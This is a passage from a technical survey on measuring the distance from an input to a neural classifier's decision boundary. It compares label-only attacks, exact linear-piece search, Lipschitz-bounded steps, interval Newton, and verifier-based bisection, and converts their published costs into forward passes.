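P(t) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(4s(t − z)))

Here z is the crossing, s sets how steeply P falls there, and ε is the error rate that remains far from the boundary. With z = 0.3, s = 10 and ε = 0.05, the original label has a probability of 95% far before the crossing, 84% at 0.25 and 50% at 0.3. If s is infinite, P jumps at the crossing, as it does for a classifier that flips labels at random. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted P along the search lines for MNIST and CIFAR10 images and found this shape for almost all of them. The shape would not fit a ray with several crossings, such as network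 A's.

The search starts with a uniform prior over a grid of values for z, s and ε. For each possible query point, it computes the mutual information between the answer and the three parameters, which is how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty about them on average. It queries the point with the highest mutual information and updates the probabilities. This point may not be the median, because a point further from the crossing can reveal more about s or ε.

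The search stops when ten more queries would save fewer than ten queries in the direction estimate that follows. A noisier classifier needs more queries for an equally good direction estimate, and the method calculates how many. If noise flips both labels at the same rate ε, the number of queries grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.23 when ε is 5%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attack on 500 MNIST images, replacing a fixed share of the labels with random other labels. The table gives median distances and queries. (Only the ratios between distances matter, since the paper also prints the same distances a hundred times smaller.)

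| Method | No noise | 5% of labels replaced | 10% of labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 0.60, 14,270 queries | 0.63, 17,856 queries | 0.65, 17,931 queries |
| HopSkipJump | 0.61, 12,844 queries | 2.16, 13,333 queries | 3.67, 13,108 queries |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three | 0.59, 38,532 queries | 0.75, 42,009 queries | 1.32, 40,813 queries |

With 5% noise, HopSkipJump's distance was 3.5 times as long as without noise. Majority voting removed most of this increase, but PopSkipJump found a shorter distance with less than half as many queries. Taking the majority of three answers cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7%, but a bisection with 15 halvings still goes wrong about one time in ten, and HopSkipJump repeats the bisection in every round.

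PopSkipJump's count rose by 25% at 5% noise, close to the predicted 23%, but hardly at all between 5% and 10%. This may be because its grid contained only two values of ε.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also sampled labels from the network's probabilities and increased the number of repeats until HopSkipJump matched PopSkipJump's distance. HopSkipJump then needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump, even with little noise. Majority voting caused only part of the difference. HopSkipJump also estimates the direction from points extremely close to the boundary, where the answers are nearly random. Using PopSkipJump's larger radius greatly reduced HopSkipJump's query count, but PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries.

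These distances measure how good the rays are, but not how precisely either method locates the crossing on them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues computed the distances by using the true probabilities to find the exact crossing on each final ray. An evaluator with label-only access can't do this, and would have to search longer along the final ray and stop when the interval for z is narrow enough, instead of using PopSkipJump's own stopping rule.

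The probabilistic search makes less than a hundredth of PopSkipJump's queries but takes about as long as the direction estimates. Like ordinary bisection, it can't batch its queries, and choosing each one requires summing about 630,000 terms on MNIST and 5.6 million on CIFAR10. Making several queries at each chosen point saves time but uses more queries. At the highest noise levels tested, a single attack could need a million queries, nearly all of them for estimating directions.

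## Exact and guaranteed answers: linear pieces, slope bounds and verified radii

Every search so far evaluates the classifier only at separate points, so it can miss a pair of crossings between two of them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes and drew lines between pairs of test images it had correctly labelled as ships. On 11% of these lines, the label changed to "plane" and back, which takes at least two crossings. Lines between two images are probably longer than most searches along a gradient, so such pairs of crossings may be rarer in those searches.

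The evaluator can rule out missed crossings by using the network's linear pieces or a bound on the slope of g. A verifier can cover all directions at once, but this takes far more computation.

### Splitting the ray into linear pieces

On a piecewise-linear network, g is made of straight pieces, so its values at the ends of the pieces determine it everywhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm called *ExactLine* that finds these ends. It takes a segment from Q to R and works through the network one layer at a time:

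1. An affine layer maps a straight segment to a straight segment, so it adds no splits.
2. At a ReLU layer, the input of unit i changes linearly from Qᵢ to Rᵢ. If these have opposite signs, the unit switches at the fraction −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) of the way along, and ExactLine splits the segment there.
3. The next layer receives a chain of straight segments. ExactLine splits each of them in the same way and maps the new split points back to the original segment. An affine map preserves ratios along a line, so a point a third of the way along a piece after the map was a third of the way along it before.

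For max-pooling, the algorithm follows the segment until a different value in the pooling window becomes the largest.

On network A, the inputs of the four ReLUs are t, t − 0.5, t − 1.25 and t − 2. Along the segment from 0 to 7, the last three change sign 1/14, 5/28 and 2/7 of the way along, at t = 0.5, 1.25 and 2. This gives four pieces:

| Piece | g at the near end | g at the far end | Crossing |
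|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | none |
| 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.875 | −0.625 | 0.9375 |
| 1.25 to 2 | −0.625 | 0.875 | 1.5625 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.875 | −0.375 | 5.5 |

The secant formula gives the exact crossing on each piece whose ends have opposite signs. The table contains all three crossings, including the one at 1.5625, which bisection cannot converge to.

With several classes, the highest-scoring rival may change within a piece, but the original class's lead over each rival is still linear there. If the original class leads every rival at both ends of a piece, it therefore leads them throughout. The first crossing must then lie in the first piece whose far end has a different label. To find it, the evaluator computes the distance at which each rival that is ahead at the far end overtakes the original class, and takes the smallest.

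Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on a network for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network outputs "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They varied the distance of another aircraft approaching head-on. ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left", and evenly spaced samples on the same line had missed it. They also varied the angle, which traces an arc in the air but a straight line in the network's inputs. Combining many such lines revealed a region behind the aircraft where the network may recommend a weak left turn towards another aircraft on the left.

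### How the number of pieces grows

ExactLine sends every split point through the remaining layers, so a segment with n pieces takes up to about (n + 1)F, plus the work of finding and sorting the splits. For network A that is 5F, less than half of what bisection needs.

Deeper networks can have many more pieces. A layer of d units can split each incoming piece up to d times, so l layers can produce on the order of d^l pieces. For example, a ReLU applied to network A's output in a second layer would switch at all three crossings and raise the number of pieces from four to seven.

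Trained networks stay far below this limit because most units keep the same sign along the whole segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces between CIFAR10 test images and a black image, and found averages of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 for three convolutional networks. At one pass per piece, the third network would need about 14,000 passes, roughly a thousand times as many as a bisection.

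The number of pieces also depends on the direction. On conventionally trained CIFAR10 networks, lines in the direction of the fast gradient sign method typically had 1.78 times as many pieces per unit of distance as random lines. On MNIST the ratio was 1.36. The rays most worth searching therefore tend to take the most computation. The slope also varies between pieces. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250%, so the first Newton step from an image relies on a poor slope.

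Networks trained with DiffAI, which trains on bounds covering a neighbourhood of each input, had about 3.4 times fewer pieces on CIFAR10. Training on attacks found by projected gradient descent reduced the number by a factor of about 1.5 on CIFAR10 but slightly increased it on MNIST. Sotoudeh and Thakur's conclusion that adversarial training makes networks more linear therefore doesn't hold in all of their tests.

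ExactLine took seconds on networks with over 60,000 units, using ordinary processors, but more than an hour on large ImageNet networks with big max-pooling layers. Storing the activations of thousands of split points can take hundreds of gigabytes on such networks, so the software divides the segment into parts. An evaluator who needs only the first crossing could start with the part nearest the input and stop when the label changes.

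Another way to stop early is to walk along the ray one linear piece at a time. A forward-mode pass gives every unit's input and its rate of change, from which the evaluator can compute where the next unit will switch. If a Newton step ends before that point, it is exact. Otherwise, the search moves only as far as the switch and tries again. On network A, the Newton step from 0 would end at 4, but a unit switches at 0.5. The Newton step from 0.5 ends at 0.9375, before the next switch at 1.25, so it is exact. Each piece takes about 2F, and the passes have to run in sequence.

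Both approaches find the first crossing only up to rounding errors in the split points. They also need a piecewise-linear network, so they don't work with a smooth activation such as tanh unless the evaluator replaces it with linear bounds.

### Steps that cannot pass the first crossing

A Lipschitz constant works for smooth networks too. Suppose the evaluator knows a number L such that |g(s) − g(t)| ≤ L|s − t| for any two points on the ray. Starting from t = 0, the search repeats the step

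t_new = t + g(t)/L

This is a Newton step that assumes the steepest possible fall instead of measuring the slope. For any s between t and t_new,

g(s) ≥ g(t) − L(s − t) > g(t) − L · g(t)/L = 0

so the original class leads all the way to the new point. If the ray has a crossing, the distances keep increasing but can never pass the first one, so they converge. The steps must then shrink to zero, which means that g is zero at the limit. Since no step has passed a zero, this is the first one. (If g touches zero there without changing sign, the search stalls even though the label doesn't change.)

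Every t the search reaches is a lower bound on the first crossing. To get an upper bound too, the evaluator can test a point slightly further out, as with the secant method. If the search reaches the largest distance of interest, that proves there is no crossing up to that distance, a proof that bisection can never give.

The steepest slope on network A has magnitude 2. With L = 2, the search moves from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.9375, and takes 3F including the final check. On network B, where Newton's method cycles forever, the search with L = 3 moves from 0 to 1.667, 2.778 and then 3. In both cases, the last step lands exactly on the crossing because the crossing lies on the steepest piece.

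Usually L is larger than the slope near the crossing. If g falls at a constant rate s, a step of g/L lowers it by s · g/L, so each step multiplies g by

1 − s/L

With a slope of 0.5 and L = √2, each step multiplies g by 0.646, so reducing g a thousandfold takes 16 forward passes. If L is 100 times the slope, the same reduction takes 688 passes. On network A, with L = 20 instead of 2, the search needs about 47 steps to get within 0.01 of the first crossing.

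The easiest way to get a valid L is to multiply the layers' *operator norms*, the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. The product is usually far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* tested this on MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer. The product gave lower bounds on the distance to a label change that averaged 0.402 for two layers and 0.102 for three, while attacks found label changes at average distances of 1.88 and 2.04. If g fell evenly over those distances, L would be about 5 times the slope for two layers and 20 times for three, and reducing g a thousandfold would take about 29 and 135 passes.

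A constant that only has to hold near the input can be smaller. The same paper's Fast-Lip algorithm computes such a constant. For the three-layer network, this raised the average lower bound from 0.102 to 0.270 and took about a second per image on one processor core. Computing the local constant exactly is NP-hard for common networks.

The slope bound L can rule out missed crossings between samples on a line. Suppose g is positive at two samples a distance h apart, with values u and v. Falling from u to zero takes a distance of at least u/L, and climbing back to v takes at least v/L, so if u + v is greater than Lh, there is no zero between the samples. An evaluator can compute all the samples in one batch and then look more closely only at the intervals that fail this test. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest using L to decide how finely to sample a line so that the output is nearly linear between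 samples, but L can't ensure that, because the slope may still jump between −L and L.

### Networks with a built-in slope bound

In a *1-Lipschitz network*, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A layer with an orthogonal weight matrix is one example. Moving the input by 1 therefore moves the vector of logits by at most 1. The difference between two logits can change by up to √2, because one can rise while the other falls. The slope bound L = √2 therefore holds for every ray, and one forward pass gives g(0)/√2 as a lower bound on the distance to that rival's boundary in any direction.

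Brau compared this bound with the distances that the iterative penalty method found on CIFAR10. For three existing 1-Lipschitz architectures, the bound averaged between 26% and 74% of the distance, depending on the network and how the inputs were scaled. If g fell evenly along the way, this percentage would equal s/L, and a thousandfold reduction would take 23 steps at 26% and six at 74%.

Computer graphics uses the same steps, called *sphere tracing*, to find where a ray of light hits a surface. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) explains them with a *signed distance function*, which gives the distance to the surface and has opposite signs inside and outside the object. Its absolute value at a point is the radius of the largest ball around the point that doesn't cut the surface, so a ray can safely advance that far in any direction.

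Neural versions have the same problem with a loose L. *Surface Reconstruction from Range Scans Under Visibility Constraints* (2026) uses a 1-Lipschitz network so that sphere tracing converges to the first surface a ray hits. The network's slopes can be well below 1, which makes the steps shorter than necessary. A faster variant estimates the largest gradient from 32,000 sample points and divides the network's output by it. This variant has no formal guarantee because the samples can miss the steepest point, as they can with CLEVER.

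Brau defines a *signed distance classifier* as a network in which the difference between any two logits equals the signed distance to the boundary between those two classes. Such a network would not need a search. The difference between its two highest logits, computed in one forward pass, is the exact distance to the boundary, and one input gradient gives the direction of the nearest boundary point.

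Brau proves that a smooth function whose gradient has length 1 around its boundary is a signed distance function close to that boundary. But the only smooth functions whose gradient has length 1 *everywhere* are affine, and an affine classifier is too simple for most tasks. Any other exact signed distance function must have a kink somewhere, as the distance to a circle does at the centre. Having more than two classes adds another constraint. The gradients of z₁ − z₂ and z₂ − z₃ add up to that of z₁ − z₃, so all three can have length 1 only if the first two are at 120° to each other.

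Brau's *unitary-gradient neural network* meets these conditions almost everywhere. Its margin averaged 93% to 96% of the distance found by the iterative penalty method. That distance is an upper bound, so the margin may be even closer to the true distance.

This guarantee comes with lower accuracy. With standard preprocessing, the unitary-gradient networks classified about 72% of CIFAR10 images correctly, compared with 78% to 79% for the other 1-Lipschitz networks and 91% for the ordinary ResNet32 in Brau's gradient experiments. Enlarging the images to 256 × 256 pixels raised the unitary-gradient networks' accuracy to about 77%. They also didn't certify a larger share of images at a given radius than the other 1-Lipschitz networks did. Because the guarantee comes from the architecture, this approach doesn't help with a network that somebody else has already trained.

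### Discarding stretches with interval Newton

A single L has to cover the steepest place on the ray. *Interval Newton* uses separate slope bounds for each stretch. Let m be the midpoint of a stretch, and suppose that every slope of g on the stretch lies in an interval S. If r is a zero on the stretch, the average slope σ between r and m also lies in S, and g(m) = σ(m − r). Solving for r gives

r = m − g(m)/σ

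Every zero in the stretch must therefore be at a point this formula gives for some σ in S, so the evaluator can discard the rest. If S contains zero, the evaluator can discard only a gap around the midpoint, and it continues searching the two remaining parts. It finds the first zero by always taking the part nearest the input.

On network A, starting from [0, 7], the search needs five stretches:

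| Stretch | g at the midpoint | Slopes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 7] | 0.5 | −2 to 2 | [0, 3.25] and [3.75, 7] |
| [0, 3.25] | 0.125 | −2 to 2 | [0, 1.5625] and [1.6875, 3.25] |
| [0, 1.5625] | 0.3125 | −2 to 2 | [0, 0.625] and [0.9375, 1.5625] |
| [0, 0.625] | 0.922 | −2 to −0.25 | nothing |
| [0.9375, 1.5625] | −0.625 | −2 to 2 | the points 0.9375 and 1.5625 |

This proves that 0.9375 is the first crossing. The search is unusually quick here because the slope bounds are exact.

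Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*. They simulate networks whose state changes continuously over time, and need the first moment at which a ReLU switches. They wrote their own interval root-finder because they could not be sure of having a bracket, and any root other than the first would be wrong. Their function is a sum of exponentials, for which bounds are fairly easy to compute, whereas bounds for a classifier have to pass through every layer.

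The simplest way to do this is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. These limits can be very loose. Between t = 2 and t = 3 on network A, g falls from 0.875 to 0.625, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −3.375 and 4.875. It treats the four ReLUs as if they varied independently, although they all depend on t. *Affine arithmetic* instead writes each value as a linear function of t plus an allowance for error. Linear layers add no error, and a ReLU adds some only if the unit might switch within the stretch. No unit switches on this stretch, so the result is exact.

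Sharp and Jacobson (2022), in *Spelunking the Deep*, tested such bounds on *neural surfaces*, networks that take a point in space and output a positive or negative number depending on whether it is outside or inside an object. Finding where a ray hits the object is the same problem as finding a first crossing. They didn't run interval Newton itself, but one of their methods also bounds the slopes:

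| Bounds | Time per stretch, relative to one evaluation | Typical length proved free of zeros | Time to trace a ray, relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2.4 | 0.011 | 34.3 |
| Intervals with slope bounds | 3.8 | 0.165 | 2.2 |
| Affine, errors combined | 4.7 | 0.306 | 1.0 |
| Affine, every error kept separate | 95.3 | 0.821 | 8.4 |

Interval arithmetic is the fastest method for a single stretch, but its stretches are so short that tracing a whole ray takes 34 times as long as with the best method.

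To trace a ray, Sharp and Jacobson's search tries a step and checks whether the bounds exclude a zero within it. If they do, the search takes the step and makes the next one 1.5 times as long. If not, it halves the step length. The objects fit in a ball of radius 1, and the search always moves forward by at least 0.001 so that it ends. It can therefore miss two crossings that are closer together than that.

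It is unclear how well these results carry over to image classifiers, most of which have far more than 1,000 units. For networks above about that size, Sharp and Jacobson suggest a variant that took 71 times as long per stretch as one evaluation.

### Bisection on a verified radius

Most of these guarantees cover only one ray, whereas the distance to the boundary is a minimum over all directions. The local error theorem for gradient rays gives a lower bound on that distance, but only if the evaluator knows a constant that nobody can compute for a real network.

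Given enough time, a *complete verifier* either proves that every input within a radius ε of x has the same label as x or finds one that doesn't. If a radius is unsafe, every larger radius is unsafe too, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. As ε grows, the answer changes from "safe" to "unsafe" only once, at the boundary distance.

The label along a ray does not have this property. On network A, the label at 3.5 is the original one, so ordinary bisection moves towards 5.5. A verifier that checks the whole interval [0, 3.5] finds it unsafe, because the label changes at 0.9375. It then finds [0, 1.75] unsafe and [0, 0.875] safe, and the search converges to the first crossing.

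A complete verifier proves both its "safe" and "unsafe" answers, so bisecting on the radius gives one radius proved safe and a larger one proved unsafe, with the boundary distance between them. HORNET's bisection on the allowed length of a change lacked this guarantee, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a radius is safe. An "unsafe" answer also comes with a counterexample, which may be closer to x than the radius tested. Bisecting the line from x to that counterexample can then lower the upper end of the bracket with a few forward passes.

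According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, the verifier Reluplex can take a few hours to verify one input of a network with only 300 hidden units. The paper therefore proposes bisection with an *incomplete* verifier, Fast-Lin, which encloses each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines and returns either "safe" or "unknown". Any radius it finds safe is a valid lower bound, but "unknown" gives no upper bound. On networks with two and three layers of 20 units, Fast-Lin certified average radii of 0.031 and 0.023, measured by the largest change in any coordinate, while the exact averages were 0.078 and 0.068. It was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

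In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used bisection with complete verifiers to find the largest safe radius of each image. They wanted the distribution of these radii because comparing networks at a single radius can be misleading. At a radius of 0.012, one MNIST network was robust on 100% of the images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

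They tested 200 possible radii between 0.001 and 0.399 and gave the verifier up to an hour for each. Bisection needs at most eight answers to search 200 values, but on 12 small MNIST networks it took 12.7 attempts per image on average and 74 at worst, because the verifier sometimes ran out of time or memory. Each image took an average of 2.8 hours of processor time, or about 13 minutes per attempt.

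Bosman and colleagues shortened the wait by testing several radii at once. If one radius is safe, all smaller ones are too, so the search can cancel their tests. It can also cancel tests of radii larger than one found to be unsafe. With two tests at a time, the average wait fell from 2.7 to 1.9 hours per image, while processor time rose from 2.8 to 3.5 hours. With eight, the wait was 1.2 hours and the processor time 7.6 hours. Sixteen took longer than eight, probably because each test had less memory.

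Radii close to the boundary distance are the hardest for the verifier, and bisection leads to them. If the verifier fails at these radii, a gap remains between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest proved unsafe. The table gives examples for test images. The radii tested were 0.002 apart for MNIST and 0.004 apart for CIFAR10, so even a search without failures leaves a gap of that size.

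| Network | Training | Images with failures inside the gap | Images with no answer at any radius | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | standard | 5% | 0% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, fully connected | adversarial | 35% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | standard | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convolutional | adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | standard | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
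| CIFAR10, convolutional | adversarial | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

The averages leave out images with no answer at any radius. On the adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, the remaining gap was wider than 0.031, the size of the changes used in its training. For a typical image, the search therefore could not determine whether the network resists changes of that size.

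## Comparing the methods in one unit of cost

The papers on these methods use different units. Brau counts evaluations, only some of which include a gradient. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues count only gradients, and studies of label-only access count queries. Converting all of these to forward passes (F) reverses some of the rankings. Running several passes in parallel can reverse them again, because the method with the least total work isn't always the first to finish.

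### Converting the published counts

The conversion counts a forward pass as F and a value with its input gradient as 2F. In Brau's experiments, Fast Outer Boundary with bisection made about 17 forward passes and one backward pass, or about 17F + F = 18F. With Newton's method, it made three or four evaluations, each with a gradient, or 6F to 8F.

Closest Boundary repeats the search for every rival class. With bisection, this takes 9 × 18F = 162F for 10 classes and 42 × 18F = 756F for 43 classes, before any early exits. Sharing the forward pass at the input would save 8F and 41F, respectively. With Newton's method, the totals are 9 × 6F = 54F and 42 × 6F = 252F. Each of DDN's 1,000 evaluations includes a gradient, so DDN takes about 2,000F.

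| Method | Access | Guarantee | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection on a known bracket | labels | a crossing | 10F to narrow it about a thousandfold |
| HopSkipJump | labels | an upper bound | 1,000F to 25,000F |
| Fast Outer Boundary, bisection | logits, one gradient | a crossing, given a bracket | 18F |
| Fast Outer Boundary, Newton | logits, gradients | a crossing, if it converges | 6F to 8F |
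| Closest Boundary, bisection | logits, one gradient per rival | an upper bound, given a bracket | 162F (10 classes), 756F (43) |
| Closest Boundary, Newton | logits, gradients | an upper bound, if it converges | 54F (10 classes), 252F (43) |
| DeepFool, three steps | logits, gradients | an upper bound, if the label changes | 31F (10 classes), 130F (43) |
| DDN | logits, gradients | an upper bound, if the label changes | 2,000F |
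| Iterative penalty | logits, gradients | an upper bound, if the label changes | 60,000F to 101,000F |
| Steps from a slope bound | logits, a valid bound | the first crossing on the ray | 16F to 688F in the earlier examples |
| ExactLine | weights | every crossing on the segment | about 2,600F to 14,000F on three CIFAR10 networks |
| Margin of a 1-Lipschitz network | logits | a lower bound in every direction | 1F |
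| Bisection with a complete verifier | weights | the boundary distance, up to a gap | 2.8 hours of processor time on small networks |

DeepFool found shorter mean distances than Closest Boundary with bisection on three of Brau's four datasets, with less than a fifth of the computation. The main reason to use Closest Boundary instead is the error theorem, which doesn't cover DeepFool.

Access to gradients saves far more network passes than the choice of root-finder does. HopSkipJump needed 20,000 queries to reach a median distance of 0.84 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that SuperDeepFool reached 0.09 on a network of the same design with 37 gradients, or at most 74F. The images and training may have differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

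### How the unit changes the ranking

Counting only gradients makes bisection appear to take less computation than Newton's method, when it takes more. Fast Outer Boundary computes one gradient with bisection and three or four with Newton's method, but bisection takes more than twice as much computation overall.

Counting gradients can also understate a saving. On the ResNet-50, the attack ALMA used 100 gradients to reach a median of 0.10, which is 2.7 times as many as SuperDeepFool used. ALMA makes a forward pass for every gradient, so it takes 200F. SuperDeepFool can compute several rivals' gradients from one forward pass, so its 37 gradients take between about 40F and 74F. ALMA could therefore need up to about five times as much compute as SuperDeepFool.

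Evaluation counts aren't directly comparable, because one method's evaluation can take about twice as much computation as another's. In Brau's comparison, CLEVER's 20 evaluations per class take 40F, while Closest Boundary's 14.7 to 17.0 evaluations take 16F to 18F.

Counting steps is worse still, because DeepFool's three steps would seem to cost less than bisection's 17.

The amount of compute assigned to a gradient is an assumption. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks on language models by their total arithmetic, counts a backward pass as 2F, the usual ratio for training. At that rate, Fast Outer Boundary would take 19F with bisection and 9F to 12F with Newton's method, so Newton's method would still take less compute, but by a smaller margin. *Risk Under Pressure* also counts the compute used by helper models that propose attacks or judge the answers, whereas the query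 counts for PARS-OPT leave out its helper models.

### AttackBench's accounting rule

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues limit every attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward pass and each backward pass as one query. An attack that makes one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. After the limit, the code that wraps the network and counts queries returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't improve. AttackBench uses the smallest label-changing perturbation found at any point, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, larger one.

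Some attacks look for a label change within a preset radius and don't try to find a smaller perturbation. AttackBench runs these at 10 different radii, which leaves about 200 queries for each. The search starts at radius 1 for Euclidean distance. It doubles the radius after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a bracket, then bisects. If an attack succeeds at 0.25 and fails at 0.125, the first four runs test 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the other six shrink the bracket to a width of about 0.002.

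Each of these bisection steps takes up to 200F, whereas a step on a ray takes F. Testing more radii would narrow the bracket further but leave fewer passes for each run, so the attack would fail more often at radii where a longer run could succeed. This happened with the ART software library's version of APGD, a preset-radius attack that adjusts its own step size. That version restarted five times at each radius instead of once and ran out of queries before it reached the small radii. With distance measured by the sum of absolute changes, it scored about 26% on CIFAR10, compared with 90.9% for the original code.

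The score, called *optimality*, compares an attack with the shortest change that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let a be the network's accuracy, D the attack's mean distance, D* the mean of the shortest distances, and ε₀ the largest of those shortest distances. Misclassified images count as zero in both means, and D counts any distance above ε₀ as ε₀. The score is then

(aε₀ − D) / (aε₀ − D*)

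An attack can get a high score even when its distances are inaccurate. With a = 1, ε₀ = 2, D* = 0.4 and D = 0.5, the attack scores 94% although its distances are 25% too long.

For Euclidean distance on CIFAR10, DDN and APGD tied for first place at 92.9%, with averages of 1,996 and 1,530 passes. No attack reached 100% under any distance measure, so even the best one missed some of the shortest known changes. The results for a single undefended network show how cost and score relate:

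- DDN scored 98.0% with 2,000 passes.
- FAB scored 96.9% with 1,981 passes.
- The original DeepFool code scored 67.2% with 28 passes.

DeepFool's 28 passes were 4 forward and 24 backward. This split fits an average of just under three steps with nine gradients each, which supports the figure of 31F for three steps.

FAB made 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes, while DDN made 1,000 of each. Their running times were almost the same, at 270 and 262 seconds, even though FAB made only about a third as many forward passes. If the passes took up all of that time, a backward pass took about 1.1 times as long as a forward pass, which is close to the assumption behind 2F.

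Cinà and colleagues found that implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack computed the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracted them. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient with one backward pass instead of two.

Pass counts didn't always predict running time. On the undefended network, the version of DeepFool in the Foolbox library needed 161 passes to reach the same score as the original, but took 21 seconds instead of 33. The original code probably handles one image at a time, while Foolbox processes a batch and keeps going until its last image is finished.

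Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that a high-scoring attack isn't necessarily efficient. On ImageNet, with distance measured by the sum of absolute changes, the attacks APGD and PDPGD scored 98.0% and 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long.

### A newer protocol with larger budgets

Scionis and colleagues count queries as AttackBench does, but they allow more of them and divide them among several attacks. Starting with no attacks, their procedure repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack would raise the average score most per added query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

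For Euclidean distance, tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average score on the 13 test networks from 98.83% to 99.56%. An evaluator who only needs a rough comparison of networks would gain little from the larger budget.

They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks at a single preset radius. AutoAttack needs more queries to test more robust networks. For Euclidean distance, it used between about 200 and 7,566 queries per image across all 30 networks, and the number rose by roughly 96 for each additional percentage point of images that stayed correctly classified. The 4,000-query combination scored at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test networks, though AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its standard radius when distance was measured as the largest change in any coordinate.

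Further queries can only shorten the distances found, so Scionis and colleagues suggest stopping early. If a new network already does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one did after 12,000, the evaluator can reject it and skip the other 8,000. The new network's estimate would still be lower at 12,000 queries, but this doesn't prove that the network is less robust, because the attacks may have missed shorter changes on the established one.

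### Total work and waiting time

Bisection takes ten passes to narrow an interval by a factor of 1,024, and each pass can start only after the previous one finishes. Alternatively, the evaluator can test 31 evenly spaced points in one batch, which splits the interval into 32 parts, then keep a part whose ends have different labels and split it into 32 again. Since 32² = 1,024, two batches give the same precision as ten halvings. The total work rises from 10F to 62F, but the evaluator waits for two rounds instead of ten.

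The extra points can also find crossings that bisection misses. On network A, bisection from [0, 7] missed the narrow band near the input and ended at 5.5. Splitting [0, 7] into 32 parts puts test points 0.219 apart, so at least one falls inside the band between 0.9375 and 1.5625. The label first changes in [0.875, 1.094], and the second batch locates the first crossing to within 0.007.

Prentice (2023), in *Efficiency of the Multisection Method*, works out how many parts are best. Splitting into N parts takes N − 1 evaluations per round, and the total number of evaluations is proportional to (N − 1)/ln N, which is smallest for bisection. But if a round takes a time of mN + c, where c is a fixed overhead, the total time is proportional to (mN + c)/ln N. This is smallest when

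N(ln N − 1) = c/m

In Prentice's tests on six simple formulas, the best N was between 43 and 140, and the predicted time was about a fifth of bisection's. The formulas took almost no time to evaluate, so most of the time was overhead. In a large network, by contrast, each additional input adds noticeable time.

AttackBench's timings allow a rough estimate. One attack with 1,990 passes took 10 seconds on a single image and 282 seconds in the main experiments, evidently for a batch of 128. That is about 5 milliseconds per pass for one image and 142 for a batch. If the time grows evenly with batch size, a batch of 31 takes about 37 milliseconds. Two such batches then take 75 milliseconds, while ten single passes take only 50. Splitting into four parts would be faster than either, since five batches of three points also give a factor of 1,024 and take about 36 milliseconds for 15F. (The two timings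 may come from different networks, so these figures are only a guide.)

Two batches of 31 therefore make sense when one input needs a quick answer and a batch of 31 takes less than five times as long as a single pass. This is likely on a small network that leaves most of the processor idle. Bisection is better when the hardware is already busy or each query costs money. *Parallelizing Bisection Root-Finding* (2018) describes long execution time as bisection's only problem and uses the method as a test case for speeding up sequential algorithms on several processor cores.

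Closest Boundary can also use batches, because its searches for different rivals are independent. With Newton's method and 10 classes, it takes 54F but needs only about six passes in sequence if all nine rivals share each batch. Fast Outer Boundary with bisection takes 18F but needs 18 passes in sequence. Closest Boundary therefore does three times as much work but finishes first if a batch of nine takes less than three times as long as a single pass. DDN can't batch its 1,000 steps this way, because each step starts from the result of the last.

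Bisection can still drop rivals early when it searches them together. The smallest far end among the current brackets is an upper bound on the nearest crossing, so the evaluator can drop any rival whose near end has reached it. Suppose two rivals have crossings at 1.2 and 5, and both searches start from [0, 7]. After one step the brackets are [0, 3.5] and [3.5, 7], so the evaluator drops the second rival. Unlike the published rule, this one doesn't depend on the order of the classes.

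Over a test set of 10,000 images, most of these advantages disappear. Different images can fill the batches, so even a strictly sequential method keeps the hardware busy, and total work decides the running time. Fast Outer Boundary with bisection then takes 180,000F and Closest Boundary with Newton's method 540,000F, so their order reverses again. On AttackBench's undefended network, 2,000 passes over 128 images took 262 seconds, or about a millisecond per pass and image. At that rate the estimates for 10,000 images are:

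- Fast Outer Boundary with bisection: 3 minutes
- Closest Boundary with bisection: 28 minutes
- DDN: almost 6 hours
- the iterative penalty method: 7 to 12 days

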